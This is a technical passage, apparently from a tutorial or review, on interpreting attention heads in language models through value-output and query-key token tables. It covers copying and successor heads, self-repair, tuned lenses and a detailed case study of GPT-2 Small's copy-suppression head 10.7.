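An analyst who wants one number for a triple of tokens therefore has to assume something about the competing keys. One option is to run the head on real text and record the sum of exp S over all other positions each time query token b appears. If Z is the median of these sums for b, a key with score s gets a weight of about exp(s) / (exp(s) + Z). The median is safer than the mean, which a few very high scores can distort.

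Wang and colleagues measured both factors for three GPT-2 Small heads they call name movers. In sentences about two people, these heads gave the recipient's name an average attention weight of 0.59. Across 500 samples, the weight on a name had a correlation above 0.81 with how far the head's output pointed along that name's unembedding vector. For these heads, attention weight times logit change describes their behavior on the task well.

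### Copying scores

A copying head raises the logit of the token it attends to, so its value-output table has high entries on the diagonal. Elhage and colleagues' summary statistic for this uses the table's eigenvalues λ_k:

`copying score = Σ λ_k / Σ |λ_k|`

A positive eigenvalue means that some mixture of tokens, when attended to, raises its own logits in the same proportions. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs whose imaginary parts cancel in the numerator. The score is 1 if all nonzero eigenvalues are real and positive, and −1 if they are all real and negative.

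Vector lengths can distort this score. The sum of the eigenvalues equals the sum of the diagonal entries, and each diagonal entry grows with the lengths of the token's input and unembedding vectors. For example, a six-token table might have diagonal entries of 10 for one token and −1 for the other five, with zeros everywhere else. The score is (10 − 5) / 15, or 0.33, although attending to any of those five tokens lowers its own logit. If the 10 is due only to longer vectors, rescaling all vectors to the same length changes it to 1 and the score to −0.67. The analyst has to rescale before computing the eigenvalues, because each eigenvector mixes many tokens, which can't be separated afterward.

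Rescaling doesn't remove every problem. A two-token table with rows (−1, −3) and (2, 4) has eigenvalues 1 and 2, so it gets the maximum score of 1, even though attending to the first token lowers that token's logit by 1.

Counting tokens avoids both difficulties. Wang and colleagues do this in their top-five test for names and call the result the copy score. All three name movers scored above 95 percent, while an average head scored below 20 percent. Two other heads, including the copy-suppression head, lower the logits of names they attend to. With the sign of W_OV reversed, these two heads scored 98 percent, against 12 percent for an average head. The score covers only names, so it doesn't measure whether a head copies other words.

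### Successor heads

Other functions appear in the off-diagonal entries. Gould and colleagues looked for heads that turn a member of a sequence into the next one, using eight sets of tokens that include numbers, days, months and letters. A head passes the test for "Monday" if the column for "Monday" ranks "Tuesday" above every other day, even if tokens that aren't days rank higher. A **successor head** passes for more than half of all the test tokens.

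They found such heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters, but some models, such as GPT-2 Large, have none. In Pythia-1.4B, one head in layer 12 scored eight times as high on the test as the next best head.

The table also shows that these heads favour members that come after the successor over members that come before it, which the test wasn't designed to find. For example, attending to "third" raises "fifth" more than "second". Gould and colleagues call this a greater-than bias.

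To see what the Pythia-1.4B head does in ordinary text, they took 128 passages of 512 tokens and measured where its direct contribution lowered the loss. About 38 percent of the reduction came from places where the correct token was the successor of a token that the head attended to strongly. The head also helped to complete acronyms, for instance attending to "Defense" when the next token was "OSD". This behavior could not have been found with a test restricted to days, months and numbers. The head does matter for the task in that test, though. In 64 prompts with numbered lists or citations, it contributed more to the correct next number or letter than any other head.

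### Scoring many relations at once

Elhelo and Geva's method, MAPS, uses effective embeddings for most heads and extends this kind of test to 20 relations, including country to capital, verb to past tense and English to Spanish. A head's score for a relation is the proportion of word pairs in which the second word is among the top k outputs for the first. For most relations, k is 10 in GPT-2, Pythia and Phi-2, but 25 in the Llama-3.1 models, which have a larger vocabulary. Computing the score with the table's sign reversed measures how far the head suppresses the same relation.

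Their control with random matrices supports the 15 percent threshold. In five of the six models, no random matrix reached it for any relation. In GPT-2 XL, 5 of 1,200 random matrices did, compared with 250 trained heads.

The scores agreed well with the outputs of heads that attended only to the word in question. When the heads attended freely, agreement stayed about the same for many relations but fell for others, such as copying in Pythia 12B, where the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.60. One head in GPT-2 Small copies 88 percent of names according to its table, but it copied 23 percent after "This is a document about" and 92 percent after a prompt that listed repeated names. The head can copy names, as its table shows, but how often it does so depends on where it attends.

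These correlations don't test the direct path. The static score and the live score both apply W_U directly to the head's output, so they can agree perfectly even if later layers discard that output.

Elhelo and Geva's ablation experiment does include the later layers. In Pythia 12B, setting 75 country-to-capital heads to zero reduced accuracy on capitals from 97 percent to 0. Removing 75 random heads left it at 95 percent, and accuracy on tasks that used other relations didn't fall. In Llama-3.1 70B, however, removing 133 country-to-language heads reduced accuracy only from 96 to 90 percent, and removing 154 noun-to-pronoun heads had no effect. The larger model may have other ways to produce these answers. Even the strong results don't show that the heads act through the direct path, because the ablation also removed their influence on later layers.

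MAPS can also describe a head without a list of relations. For each of 2,224 heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B, the language model GPT-4o received 30 tokens on which the head acts strongly, with its top five outputs for each, and described any pattern. It reported a pattern for 62 percent of the heads. One head links units of time to longer ones, such as weeks to months and months to years.

Five graduate students then checked a random sample of 272 heads. In 80 percent of cases, GPT-4o was right about whether a pattern existed, and in 87 percent of its errors it described a pattern that the students couldn't see. About 17 percent of the sampled heads therefore received a label without a visible pattern, so the 62 percent figure is probably too high. The students compared the labels only with the tables, not with the heads' behaviour on text.

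### What later layers do with the output

The last step of the value-output table applies W_U directly to the head's output. In GPT-2 Small, this omits most of the computation the model uses to continue a sequence. Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, gave the model sentences containing sequences of numerals, number words or months. They measured performance as the logit of the next member of the sequence minus the logit of the latest one.

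Head 9.1 attends to the latest member. Removing it reduced performance by 28 to 43 percent, depending on the type of sequence. Removing MLP 9, which comes immediately after it, reduced performance by more than 90 percent, even though the direct path from head 9.1 was still open. Lan and colleagues suggest that the head passes on the latest member and MLP 9 is mainly responsible for finding the next one. Ablation alone can't establish this, because MLP 9 may also use information from elsewhere.

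How much of a head's output reaches W_U unchanged depends on the head's layer. In a model with the GPT-2 Small architecture, Oskin found that a vector written before the second layer kept about 10% of its direction at the output. A vector written in the last third of the layers kept up to 80%, though the top layer preserved less than the layers just below it.

A middle-layer head may therefore write something useful even when its list of top tokens is meaningless. Oskin tested links between components in the middle of the model, using token vectors made for each layer by substituting each token into real contexts and averaging the resulting states at that layer. When the writing component's output was expressed through the unembedding and the reading component's weights through the layer's token vectors, their correlation was −0.02, as if they were unconnected. When both were expressed through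 the layer's token vectors, it was 0.28. Comparing W_OV e with these vectors, instead of with the rows of W_U, shows which tokens a later layer might detect in the head's output.

### Erased outputs

A later layer can also remove what a head wrote. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, followed the output of one first-layer head through a four-layer model. If b is the head's output and a is the residual stream at a later point, the projection ratio

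`a · b / |b|²`

is 1 when the output is fully present and 0 when it has gone. The ratio stayed near 1 through the second layer. In the third layer, six of the eight attention heads wrote in the opposite direction and together removed about 91 percent of the output, which brought the ratio down to 0.12. When the researchers subtracted the first head's output from the value inputs of those six heads, the ratio stayed at 0.91. Most of the erasure was therefore a response to what the first head had written.

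Direct logit attribution, which applies W_U to a component's output on a given prompt, still counts the erased head's output as a contribution to the logits. Janiak and colleagues computed how much the erased head and the erasing heads each contributed to the logit difference between the model's top two predictions. The two contributions had a correlation of −0.70, and on average the erasing heads cancelled about 61 percent of the erased head's apparent contribution.

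They then wrote four prompts on which the attribution is misleading. One prompt says that something is in the cupboard, "either on the top or on the", and the model correctly predicts "bottom". According to direct logit attribution, the first-layer head favours "bottom" over "top". But this effect hardly changed when the researchers replaced the head's input with any of 300 unrelated texts. The head favours "bottom" regardless of its input, so the effect can't come from information in the prompt.

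A head like this should have high values for "bottom" in nearly every column of its value-output table. Subtracting each row's frequency-weighted average over attended tokens removes this constant preference and leaves the part that depends on the attended token. That part may also be erased later, so the correction is only a first check.

Janiak and colleagues studied a single head in a small model, but Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found partial erasure on a larger scale. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer's output tends to oppose the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If both outputs have the same norm, the second layer removes about a fifth of what the first wrote. The effect is strongest in the first two thirds of the layers. The next layer cancels some directions almost completely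 and reinforces others.

Patrawala and colleagues found no such pattern in GPT-2 or Phi. GPT-2 has been the usual test model for token tables, so results from it may make the direct path look more reliable than it is in newer models. The finding doesn't rule out erasure in GPT-2, because the measurement compares whole layers and could miss the removal of one head's output two layers later.

### Separating direct from indirect effects

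To find out how much of a head's influence the value-output table can describe, the analyst replaces the head's output on chosen routes only. The replacement is usually the head's average output or its output on unrelated text. The head's output reaches the logits both through the later layers and by staying in the residual stream until the end, which gives three measurements:

| Effect | Later layers receive | Final stream contains |
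|---|---|---|
| Direct | Original output | Replacement |
| Indirect | Replacement | Original output |
| Total | Replacement | Replacement |

To measure the direct effect, the analyst runs the model normally and, just before the final LayerNorm, subtracts the head's output and adds the replacement. To measure the indirect effect, the analyst runs the model with the replacement in place and swaps the original output back in just before the final LayerNorm. The direct and indirect changes in a logit add up to the total change, apart from the effect of the final normalisation. For example, a direct change of −1.0 and an indirect change of +0.4 give a total of −0.6.

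Gould and colleagues made all three measurements for the successor head in Pythia-1.4B. With mean ablation, sequence continuation accounted for 38 percent of the head's useful direct effect and 27 percent of its useful total effect, but only 6.5 percent of its useful indirect effect. These are shares within each measurement, so they don't show which effect was largest. But they suggest that the head continues sequences mainly through the direct path and uses its indirect path mostly for other things. The value-output table therefore seems to describe sequence continuation well in this model, though it does so poorly in GPT-2 Small because of the dependence on MLP 9.

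Papers use the word "direct" differently. Wang and colleagues' path patching holds the other attention heads fixed but lets the head's output pass through later MLP layers. An effect they call direct could therefore include a contribution through MLP 9, which the value-output table leaves out. A test of the table has to exclude paths through later MLP layers too.

If the indirect effect is large, the analyst can trace it one component at a time by giving the replacement to a single later component, such as MLP 9, and keeping the inputs of all the others at their recorded values. The change in the logits then measures the head's effect on the output through that component.

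### Self-repair

Removing a head often lowers the correct token's logit by less than the head's direct effect would predict. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define the difference as

`self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect`

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit directly, and removing it lowers the logit by 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

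In one study, researchers replaced the outputs of individual heads with outputs from unrelated text, using a million tokens for most of the models. For many heads in later layers, the rest of the model partly compensated for the change, an effect called self-repair, but the amount varied widely from token to token. Sometimes the compensation exceeded the head's original effect, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction. Analysts therefore can't recover direct effects from ablation results by applying a standard correction.

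Some of this repair needs no response from any other head or MLP layer. Let S and S' be the final LayerNorm's scaling factors before and after the ablation. If all later components stay fixed, the change in logit is

`(S/S' − 1) × original logit + (S/S') × change in direct effect`

Removing a head usually shrinks the final residual vector, so S/S' is slightly above 1 and every remaining contribution grows. Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S' is 1.02. Rescaling adds 0.30 to the logit and losing the head's contribution subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this mechanism may account for about 30 percent of self-repair. They examined one head in detail on the tokens where its direct effects were largest. The ratio exceeded 1 on 91 percent of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output from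 unrelated text, and on all of them when they replaced it with zeros.

The rest of self-repair has two possible explanations, with different implications for the value-output table. A backup component may become active only when the head is ablated. The direct effect is then a fair measure of what the head normally contributes, and ablation understates it. Alternatively, a later component may always cancel part of the head's effect, so that ablating the head also removes the cancellation. The smaller change under ablation is then the head's real net effect, and the table overstates it.

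In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue for constant opposition. They varied a component's signal in steps from its normal value to the opposite one, instead of only removing it. A backup should stay idle until the signal falls below some level, whereas constant opposition should shrink in proportion to the signal. In four models judging whether statements were true, 68 of the 81 later directions tested responded roughly in proportion, with 52 opposing the signal and 16 reinforcing it. In GPT-2 Small's circuit for completing sentences with names, 7 of the 10 heads that could be tested fitted the pattern, and all 7 opposed the signal.

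Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5 percent of the response they examined to renormalisation, compared with Rushing and Nanda's 30 percent. The estimates come from different tasks, models and interventions, so they don't directly conflict. Rushing and Nanda removed whole heads on ordinary text, while Ahmad and colleagues mostly changed one or two neurons.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports 0.97 logits of repair in GPT-2 XL after the removal of ten heads that retrieve the answer. Of this, 0.32 came from copy-suppression heads opposing the answer less than usual and 0.51 from changes in all other heads and MLP layers. The second figure may include other components that normally oppose the answer, as well as true backups. To tell the two apart, an analyst can scale the output of the head under study to 100, 75, 50, 25 and 0 percent and plot each later component's contribution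 to the logit. A straight line suggests constant opposition, and a sudden change suggests a backup.

### When to use a trained lens

A trained lens is an alternative to applying W_U directly. The best-known example, the tuned lens, learns a matrix A and a bias vector for each layer, which convert the residual stream at that layer into a vector that W_U can read. Training makes the resulting prediction match the model's final one as closely as possible. For a head whose output enters the stream at that layer, the table becomes

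`W_U A W_OV E`

where E contains the token vectors. The analyst can drop the bias because it adds the same amount to every column.

The matrix A approximates what later layers do on average. Oskin found that about three quarters of what a layer adds to the residual stream is a fixed linear function of its input, which suggests that one matrix could capture much of the later layers' effect. But Oskin decided against trained tools because each is a second model that the analyst has to understand. A lens is also trained on whole residual vectors, not on the outputs of single heads. If a head's output usually occurs with another component's output that predicts "Tuesday", the lens may attribute that prediction to the head.

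Gould and colleagues avoided this problem by applying the tuned lens to GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1.4B just after MLP0, to test whether the models could already predict the next member of a sequence. The models could do so for less than 1 percent of tokens, and instead predicted common continuations, such as "time" after "first". This supports the view that a later component, such as the successor head, has to supply the next member.

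For heads in the last third of the model, W_U is usually the better choice. Any claim about the direct path requires W_U, because a trained lens mixes in indirect effects. A trained lens is more useful for a middle-layer head with a small direct effect and a large total effect. The lens's top tokens suggest what the head might contribute through later layers, and ablating the paths through those layers can test this.

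## A worked case: the copy-suppression head in GPT-2 Small

McDougall and colleagues built both token tables for head 7 of layer 10 in GPT-2 Small (head 10.7) and then tested them against the running model. The tables are unusually clean, but only some of the tests support them, so this head is a good case for judging how far to trust a clean table.

After "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers of GPT-2 Small predict "love", because the word has just appeared. Head 10.7 attends from "and" back to "love" and lowers the logit of "love", which makes "war" the top prediction. If we ablate the head, the model predicts "love" instead. McDougall and colleagues call this **copy suppression**. When earlier components predict a token that already occurs in the text, the head attends to that occurrence and lowers the token's logit.

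### The head's effect on ordinary text

To check that this behaviour is common, McDougall and colleagues mean-ablated the head on OpenWebText and sampled from the 5 percent of completions that it affected most. These completions account for half of the head's total benefit to the loss. A completion counted as copy suppression if it met three conditions:

- The logit lens, applied to the head's input, had a token from the text among its top ten predictions.
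- That token was one of the two that the head attended to most.
- It was also among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most.

About 80 percent of the sampled completions met all three. In one, the text reads "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess", the correct next word is "passwords", and the head suppresses a second "Adobe".

The direct path carries most of the head's effect. Ablating that path raised the average loss by 0.0102, while ablating all the indirect paths raised it by only 0.0016. A value-output table covers only the direct path, so it leaves out relatively little here. Up to half of the indirect effect runs through head 11.10, a second copy-suppression head in the next layer, which has less to suppress once head 10.7 has suppressed a prediction.

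### The value-output table

McDougall and colleagues used MLP0's output, without the raw embedding, as the token vector. The table is therefore `W_U W_OV MLP0(W_E)`.

If the head suppresses whatever it attends to, the diagonal entry should be among the lowest in its column. It is one of the ten lowest for 84.70 percent of the vocabulary, compared with the 0.02 percent expected in a random table. For 98.86 percent of tokens, it is in the lowest 5 percent of the column.

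To compare this with real text, they ran the model on OpenWebText and selected every pair of positions where the head's attention weight was above 10 percent. For each pair, they computed the direct effect on the logits of what the head moved from the attended position. The attended token was among the ten most suppressed in 78.24 percent of cases. The small drop from 84.70 percent suggests that context at the attended position seldom changes what the head suppresses. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, though, because the 84.70 percent figure counts each vocabulary token once, while the 78.24 percent figure counts common tokens many times.

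Many of the exceptions are function words, such as "of", "that", "the" and "in". This fits the idea that the head corrects naive copying, since seeing "of" once gives little reason to expect it again. But function words also tend to have short unembedding vectors in GPT-2 Small. Each diagonal entry is a dot product with the token's unembedding vector, so a short vector brings the entry closer to zero and could produce some of these exceptions by itself.

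The diagonal also misses suppression of related tokens. In 42 percent of the real-text pairs, the attended token ranked between second and tenth among the most suppressed tokens. In 90 percent of those cases, the most suppressed token was a close relative, such as "prison" when the head attended to "prisons", or the same word with a capital letter or a leading space. Related tokens have similar vectors, but their average cosine similarity in these cases was only 0.52, and McDougall and colleagues doubt that similarity alone explains the pattern. They suggest that the head suppresses a word in all its forms.

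### The query-key table and its controls

Because the head is in a late layer, the query vector for "love" is its unembedding vector, which represents a residual stream containing only a prediction of "love". The keys are again MLP0's outputs. With queries and keys scaled to a norm of sqrt(768) and biases omitted, the table is `W_U W_QK MLP0(W_E)`.

In 95.72 percent of rows, the diagonal entry is the largest of the 50,257. So whichever token the model predicts, the head nearly always gives its highest attention score to that same token as a key.

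Because GPT-2 uses one matrix for embedding and unembedding, this result needs the control with effective embeddings on both sides, which gave a much weaker diagonal. The version of the paper that McDougall and colleagues published in 2024 gives the median rank of the diagonal entry for several choices of vector, both for head 10.7 and for head 3.0, a duplicate-token head that attends to earlier copies of the current token:

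| Head | Query vectors | Median rank with raw embeddings as keys | Median rank with MLP0's output as keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | Unembedding | 166 | 1 |
| 10.7 | Raw or effective embedding | 4,005 to 4,171 | 65 to 79 |
| 3.0 | Unembedding | 3,491 | 1,937 |
| 3.0 | Raw or effective embedding | 8,050 to 8,163 | 2 |

Head 10.7 has its best diagonal when the query is a prediction, while head 3.0 has its best when the query is the current token. For the name movers, the heads that copy names in sentences about two people, no combination gives a median rank better than 561. The same vectors give very different results in other heads, so the strong diagonal of head 10.7 is a property of its own weights.

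But a median rank of 65 to 79 out of 50,257 is still very high, so head 10.7 matches similar vectors to some extent. The control shows only that it matches predictions much better.

Using raw embeddings on both the query and key sides, as Dar and colleagues did for GPT-2 Medium, would have put the typical diagonal entry of head 10.7 around rank 4,000 and hidden the pattern. On the key side, adding the raw embedding to MLP0's output changes this head's median rank by at most one.

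Unembedding and raw-embedding queries give different results, even though GPT-2 uses the same matrix for both, because McDougall and colleagues used TransformerLens with all its weight processing turned on. This processing folds the final LayerNorm's weights into the unembedding and subtracts the average over the vocabulary, so the two sets of vectors are no longer the same. An analyst who repeats the experiment with unprocessed weights may get a weaker diagonal.

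McDougall and colleagues also computed the query-key table for all 384 heads in GPT-2 Medium. The two heads with the most prominent diagonals were among the three that wrote most strongly against the correct name in sentences about two people. So a search using only the weights found heads that also stand out in behaviour, but it doesn't establish what those heads do across ordinary text. Negative heads can also play different roles. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) found that head 19.1 in GPT-2 Medium lowers the logit of the repeated name, which is the wrong answer, whereas the negative heads in GPT-2 Small lower the logit of the right one.

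### An ablation that keeps only copy suppression

Clean tables don't show how much of the head's work they describe. To estimate this, McDougall and colleagues deleted everything the head does except copy suppression and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Their method, copy suppression-preserving ablation (CSPA), places two restrictions on the head.

Under the **output restriction**, CSPA projects the vector that the head moves from each attended position onto the unembedding vector of the token at that position, and keeps the result only if it is negative. The vector moved from "love" can still lower the logit of "love", but CSPA discards its components in the other 767 dimensions.

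The **attention restriction** limits which positions may contribute. CSPA applies the logit lens at the current position and ranks the tokens in the text by how strongly the model predicts them. It keeps the contributions from the top 5 percent and replaces each of the others with its average. After "All's fair in love and", CSPA keeps the contribution from "love" because the model already predicts "love".

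To score the result, let π be the model's normal distribution over next tokens and π' the distribution after an ablation. The KL divergence between them is

`D(π || π') = Σ_c π(c) log( π(c) / π'(c) )`

which is zero when the distributions are identical. McDougall and colleagues averaged it over OpenWebText for CSPA and for mean ablation of the head's direct effect, and computed

`effect explained = 1 − D_CSPA / D_MA`

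For example, if mean ablation gives an average divergence of 0.05 and CSPA gives 0.01, copy suppression explains 80 percent of the effect.

| Restriction | Effect explained |
|---|---|
| Attention only | 95.2% |
| Output only | 81.1% |
| Both | 76.9% |

The score rises to 88.1 percent on the one percent of completions where the head matters most.

Most of the loss comes from the output restriction. A likely reason is that the head also suppresses related tokens. A vector that lowers "prison" more than "prisons" doesn't lie along the unembedding of "prisons".

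The 95.2 percent comes from a less strict test than it seems, because the attention restriction only limits which positions may contribute. The remaining positions keep the attention weights that the head computed from its full input. The result therefore shows that the head's effect comes from tokens the model already predicts, but not that the head attends to them through their unembedding vectors, which is an assumption behind the query-key table.

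### Weaknesses of the 76.9 percent figure

McDougall and colleagues applied CSPA to every head in layers 9 to 11. Head 10.7 scored highest, at 76.9 percent, but many others scored above 50 percent. Ordinary heads should score near zero if CSPA measures only copy suppression. One plausible reason for their high scores is that copying heads also attend to tokens the model predicts, and so pass the attention restriction. Head 10.7's score should therefore be compared with those of neighbouring heads, which it exceeds by much less than 76.9 points.

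KL divergence can also be small when the loss changes a lot. Suppose an ablation halves the probability of the correct token from 0.001 to 0.0005 and spreads the difference over the other tokens in proportion to their probabilities. The loss rises by 0.69, but the KL divergence is only about 0.0002. CSPA is likely to miss such changes because its attention restriction keeps only tokens that the model already predicts strongly.

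McDougall and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation using the loss instead of the KL divergence. CSPA recovered 82 percent of the net change in loss, but only 45 percent of the absolute change. The two figures differ because errors in opposite directions cancel in the net change. If CSPA raises the loss by 0.1 too much on one completion and lowers it by 0.1 too much on another, the net error is zero, but the absolute error is 0.1 on each. Many errors can cancel in this way because head 10.7 makes the prediction worse on almost as many completions as it improves. On the one percent of completions with the largest changes in loss, CSPA recovered 73.3 percent of the absolute change.

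The lower figure better indicates whether the description predicts what the head does on a given word. Copy suppression accounts for most of the head's large effects but less than half the typical size of its effects on the loss.

### Replacing the keys and queries

The tables are based on the assumptions that a key is an effective embedding and that a query is an unembedding vector. McDougall and colleagues tested each assumption by removing everything except the assumed vector from the head's real input.

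To test the keys, they took the 5 percent of completions where the head was most useful and, in each, the two tokens that received the most attention, excluding the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token. They projected the head's key input at those positions onto the token's effective embedding and recomputed the attention. The average weight on these tokens was 0.21 before the projection. The median change was −0.09, and for a quarter of the tokens the weight fell by 0.19 or more. When they used the context-free residual state instead of the effective embedding, the median change shrank to −0.06. The layers between MLP0 and the head therefore add something to the key that depends only on the token and affects the head's attention. The remaining change of −0.06 is still large compared with 0.21, and context at the key position is the likely cause.

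For the queries, projecting the input onto the unembedding vector of the attended token again reduced attention substantially in many cases. Removing that direction and keeping only the perpendicular part also reduced attention. The two drops were correlated across prompts, so when the unembedding direction mattered a lot, the perpendicular part usually did too. The perpendicular part thus seems to support copy suppression, since it could sustain attention without the unembedding direction in only a few cases.

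In sentences about two people, the two layer-9 heads that contribute most to the copy-suppression head's query are name movers. When each one's contribution is split into a part along the name's unembedding and a part perpendicular to it, the perpendicular part has slightly more weight. The unembedding direction still has a causal effect. When McDougall and colleagues added increasing multiples of it to the copy-suppression head's query input, attention to the name increased.

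They also used a name mover's full output as the query vector, including the perpendicular part. For each of 141 names, they ranked the name's score with itself among its scores with all the names, from highest to lowest. The median rank was 1 for heads 10.7 and 11.10 with either name mover. For three backup heads, which take over when the name movers fail, the median rank was between 136 and 141, so those heads avoid a name that a name mover has already copied. When they replaced the name movers' output with output from unrelated prompts, head 10.7 attended to both names almost equally, with a difference in weight of 0.08.

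In the hardest test, McDougall and colleagues rebuilt the head's attention on ordinary text. They recomputed each token's attention score using only the part of the query along that token's unembedding vector, while keeping the real keys and leaving the output unrestricted. This recovered only 25 percent of the head's effect, measured by KL divergence as before.

Many of the failures involved proper nouns. The real head attended most to a capitalised word nine times as often as the reconstruction did. In response, McDougall and colleagues projected the query onto the space spanned by the unembeddings of the token and all its related tokens, such as "pier" and "Pier". They also fitted a scale and an offset for each token in the vocabulary and applied them to that token's score. The result on held-out text was 61 percent.

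Fitting two numbers per token adds about 100,000 parameters, so the 61 percent no longer comes from the weights alone. The fit also leaves 39 percent unexplained. In 57 of 6,000 test cases, the reconstruction differed from the model by a KL divergence of 0.1 or more, and in 39 of those cases the head attended most to a capitalised word. McDougall and colleagues take this as a sign that the reconstruction misses cases of copy suppression, rather than that the head has a second, unrelated function.

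### How a near-perfect diagonal coexists with these failures

The 95.72 percent and the 25 percent measure different things. The first comes from the diagonal, which shows which key scores highest when the query contains only one prediction. The 25 percent measures how well the reconstruction reproduces the attention weights when the query also contains much else.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the keys "love", "fair" and BOS score 12, 4 and 8 in the table's row for "love". Softmax then gives the diagonal entry, "love", a weight of 0.98. In the running model, the prediction of "love" is only part of the residual stream, and after normalisation it might have a quarter of the length that the table assumes. It would then contribute scores of 3, 1 and 2. Suppose the rest of the query adds 2, 0 and 1 to these.

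| Query | "love" | "fair" | BOS | Weight on "love" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table row | 12 | 4 | 8 | 0.98 |
| Prediction at its real length | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Full query | 5 | 1 | 3 | 0.87 |

"Love" ranks first in every row, so a test based on ranks can't distinguish the three queries. But removing the rest of the query lowers the weight on "love" from 0.87 to 0.67, and the head's output shrinks in proportion.

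A second problem is that ranks don't show how rows compare with each other. The model can predict several of a text's tokens at once, with different strengths, and the head has to divide its attention among them. The diagonal doesn't show whether a weakly predicted surname should get more attention than a strongly predicted common noun. The fitted scales and offsets address this directly, and the failures on capitalised words suggest that the comparison between rows matters.

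The diagonal also weights every vocabulary token equally, although common words appear far more often than rare ones in real text. It uses an idealised key for each token, whereas keys in real text carry information about context.

In a post on the project, McDougall, Conmy and Rushing describe how this misled them. For a long time they were convinced that the unembedding was the main input to the query, because every experiment they had run made it look that way. Only the projection test showed otherwise. They name the query input as the main limitation of the work and advise trying to disprove one's own hypothesis with experiments as early as possible. For token tables, the projection test should therefore come straight after the diagonal, and it needs only a modest sample of text.

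### Copy suppression since 2023

Later work supports the general description of head 10.7. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) examined prompts that name a country and ask for a fact about it, and identified heads 10.7 and 11.10 as the two negative heads. Both mainly suppress the country named in the prompt rather than the answer, as copy suppression predicts. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) split the output of GPT-2 Small's layer-10 attention into learned features without starting from token tables. It found suppression features, with head 10.7 as the largest contributor. This is evidence about what the head writes, but the perpendicular part of its query remains unexplained.

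Copy suppression also explains a behaviour that at first looked separate, in which a head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token and lowers that token's logit. An induction head does the opposite and raises it. Across several model families, McDougall and colleagues found that heads which did this suppression on repeated random tokens also tended to suppress names in sentences about two people. An analyst who studied only one of these tasks might have concluded that the head was specialised for it.

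Larger models such as Llama-2 7B and 13B also have copy-suppression heads, but the strongest had a much smaller direct effect on the logits than those in the GPT-2 models. McDougall, Conmy and Rushing report finding no other head as clean as 10.7 when they projected outputs onto unembedding directions.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* used the two tables to search for copy-suppression heads in the Pythia models, which have separate embedding and unembedding matrices. For 2,048 random tokens, it measured how often a token was among the five that the head suppressed most when attending to it, and how often the token's own key was among the top five when its unembedding was the query. A head's score is the lower of the two proportions. One head scored at least 0.5 in the 410-million-parameter model, and two did in the 12-billion-parameter model. Each model's two highest-scoring heads together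 suppressed the correct name by about 25 percent of the logit difference between the names in the smaller model and about 5 percent in the larger one. The tables can therefore still be used to find copy-suppression heads in larger models, but a high score doesn't mean that a head has much influence.

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) uses CSPA as a score to track copy-suppression heads through training. Many unrelated heads in GPT-2 Small score above 50 percent, so the score is more useful for comparing heads or checkpoints than as an absolute value.

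A different mechanism can also produce similar tables. The small attention-only models in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) develop a suppressing head that attends to the same tokens as a copying head. The two heads work in parallel, so the suppressing head can't be responding to the copying head's prediction. It seems to slightly adjust the copying head's effect.

Researchers are still unsure why models learn such heads. McDougall and colleagues offered three explanations: the heads reduce overconfidence, they correct careless copying by earlier layers, or they counteract the tendency of a model with tied embeddings to repeat the current token. Removing the direct effect of head 10.7 turns GPT-2 Small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident, which fits the first explanation but might be a side effect. The third can't be the full explanation, because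 Pythia has such heads but doesn't tie its embeddings.

The second explanation predicts that suppression should appear together with copying or after it. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) used sentences about two people to test Pythia models at different points in training. Early on, the models wrongly preferred the repeated name. At step 2,000, the 160-million-parameter model chose correctly between the two names only 32 percent of the time. Copying heads were already active by then, but the head that later suppresses the repeated name gave it less than 1 percent of its attention. Transplanting that head's final weights into the early model recovered between 35 and 68 percent of the eventual improvement, depending on model size. Suppression therefore appeared after copying, which fits the second explanation. But they chose the head for its effect on this one task,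 so its role on ordinary text may differ from that of head 10.7.

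## Testing the tables and finding where they fail

Head 10.7's table has a near-perfect diagonal, yet much of the head's attention disappeared when its real queries were reduced to the vectors that the table assumes. Four tests can detect this kind of mismatch between a table and its head, and each takes more work and gives stronger evidence than the one before.

### Comparing table scores with measured attention

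The first test only requires running the model normally on a few hundred passages. At each position, the analyst compares the head's attention weights with the table scores for the same tokens. The head can attend only to tokens in the passage, so the analyst ranks those, not the whole vocabulary. Useful statistics are the rank correlation between scores and weights, and how often the highest-scoring token gets the most attention. The analyst should leave out the first position, because it often attracts attention whatever token is there.

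Ranks ignore margins, so the analyst should also apply softmax to the table scores and compare the resulting weights with the real ones. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, measure the overlap by intersection over union:

`IoU = Σ min(A_ij, Â_ij) / Σ max(A_ij, Â_ij)`

where A is the real attention and Â the prediction. Each row of both sums to 1, so if on average a share δ of the attention is in the wrong place, IoU equals (1 − δ) / (1 + δ). An IoU of 0.9 means that about 5 percent is misplaced, and 0.69 means about 18 percent.

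Hayes and colleagues had a language model write short Python programs that predict a head's attention from the text alone. Like a token table, such a program has no access to the residual stream. On simple stories, the best program for each head reached a mean IoU of 0.69 in GPT-2 Small, 0.74 in TinyLlama-1.1B and 0.79 in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. But for 95.8 percent of the GPT-2 heads, the best program was written for a different head. A good match therefore doesn't show that a description is specific to the head.

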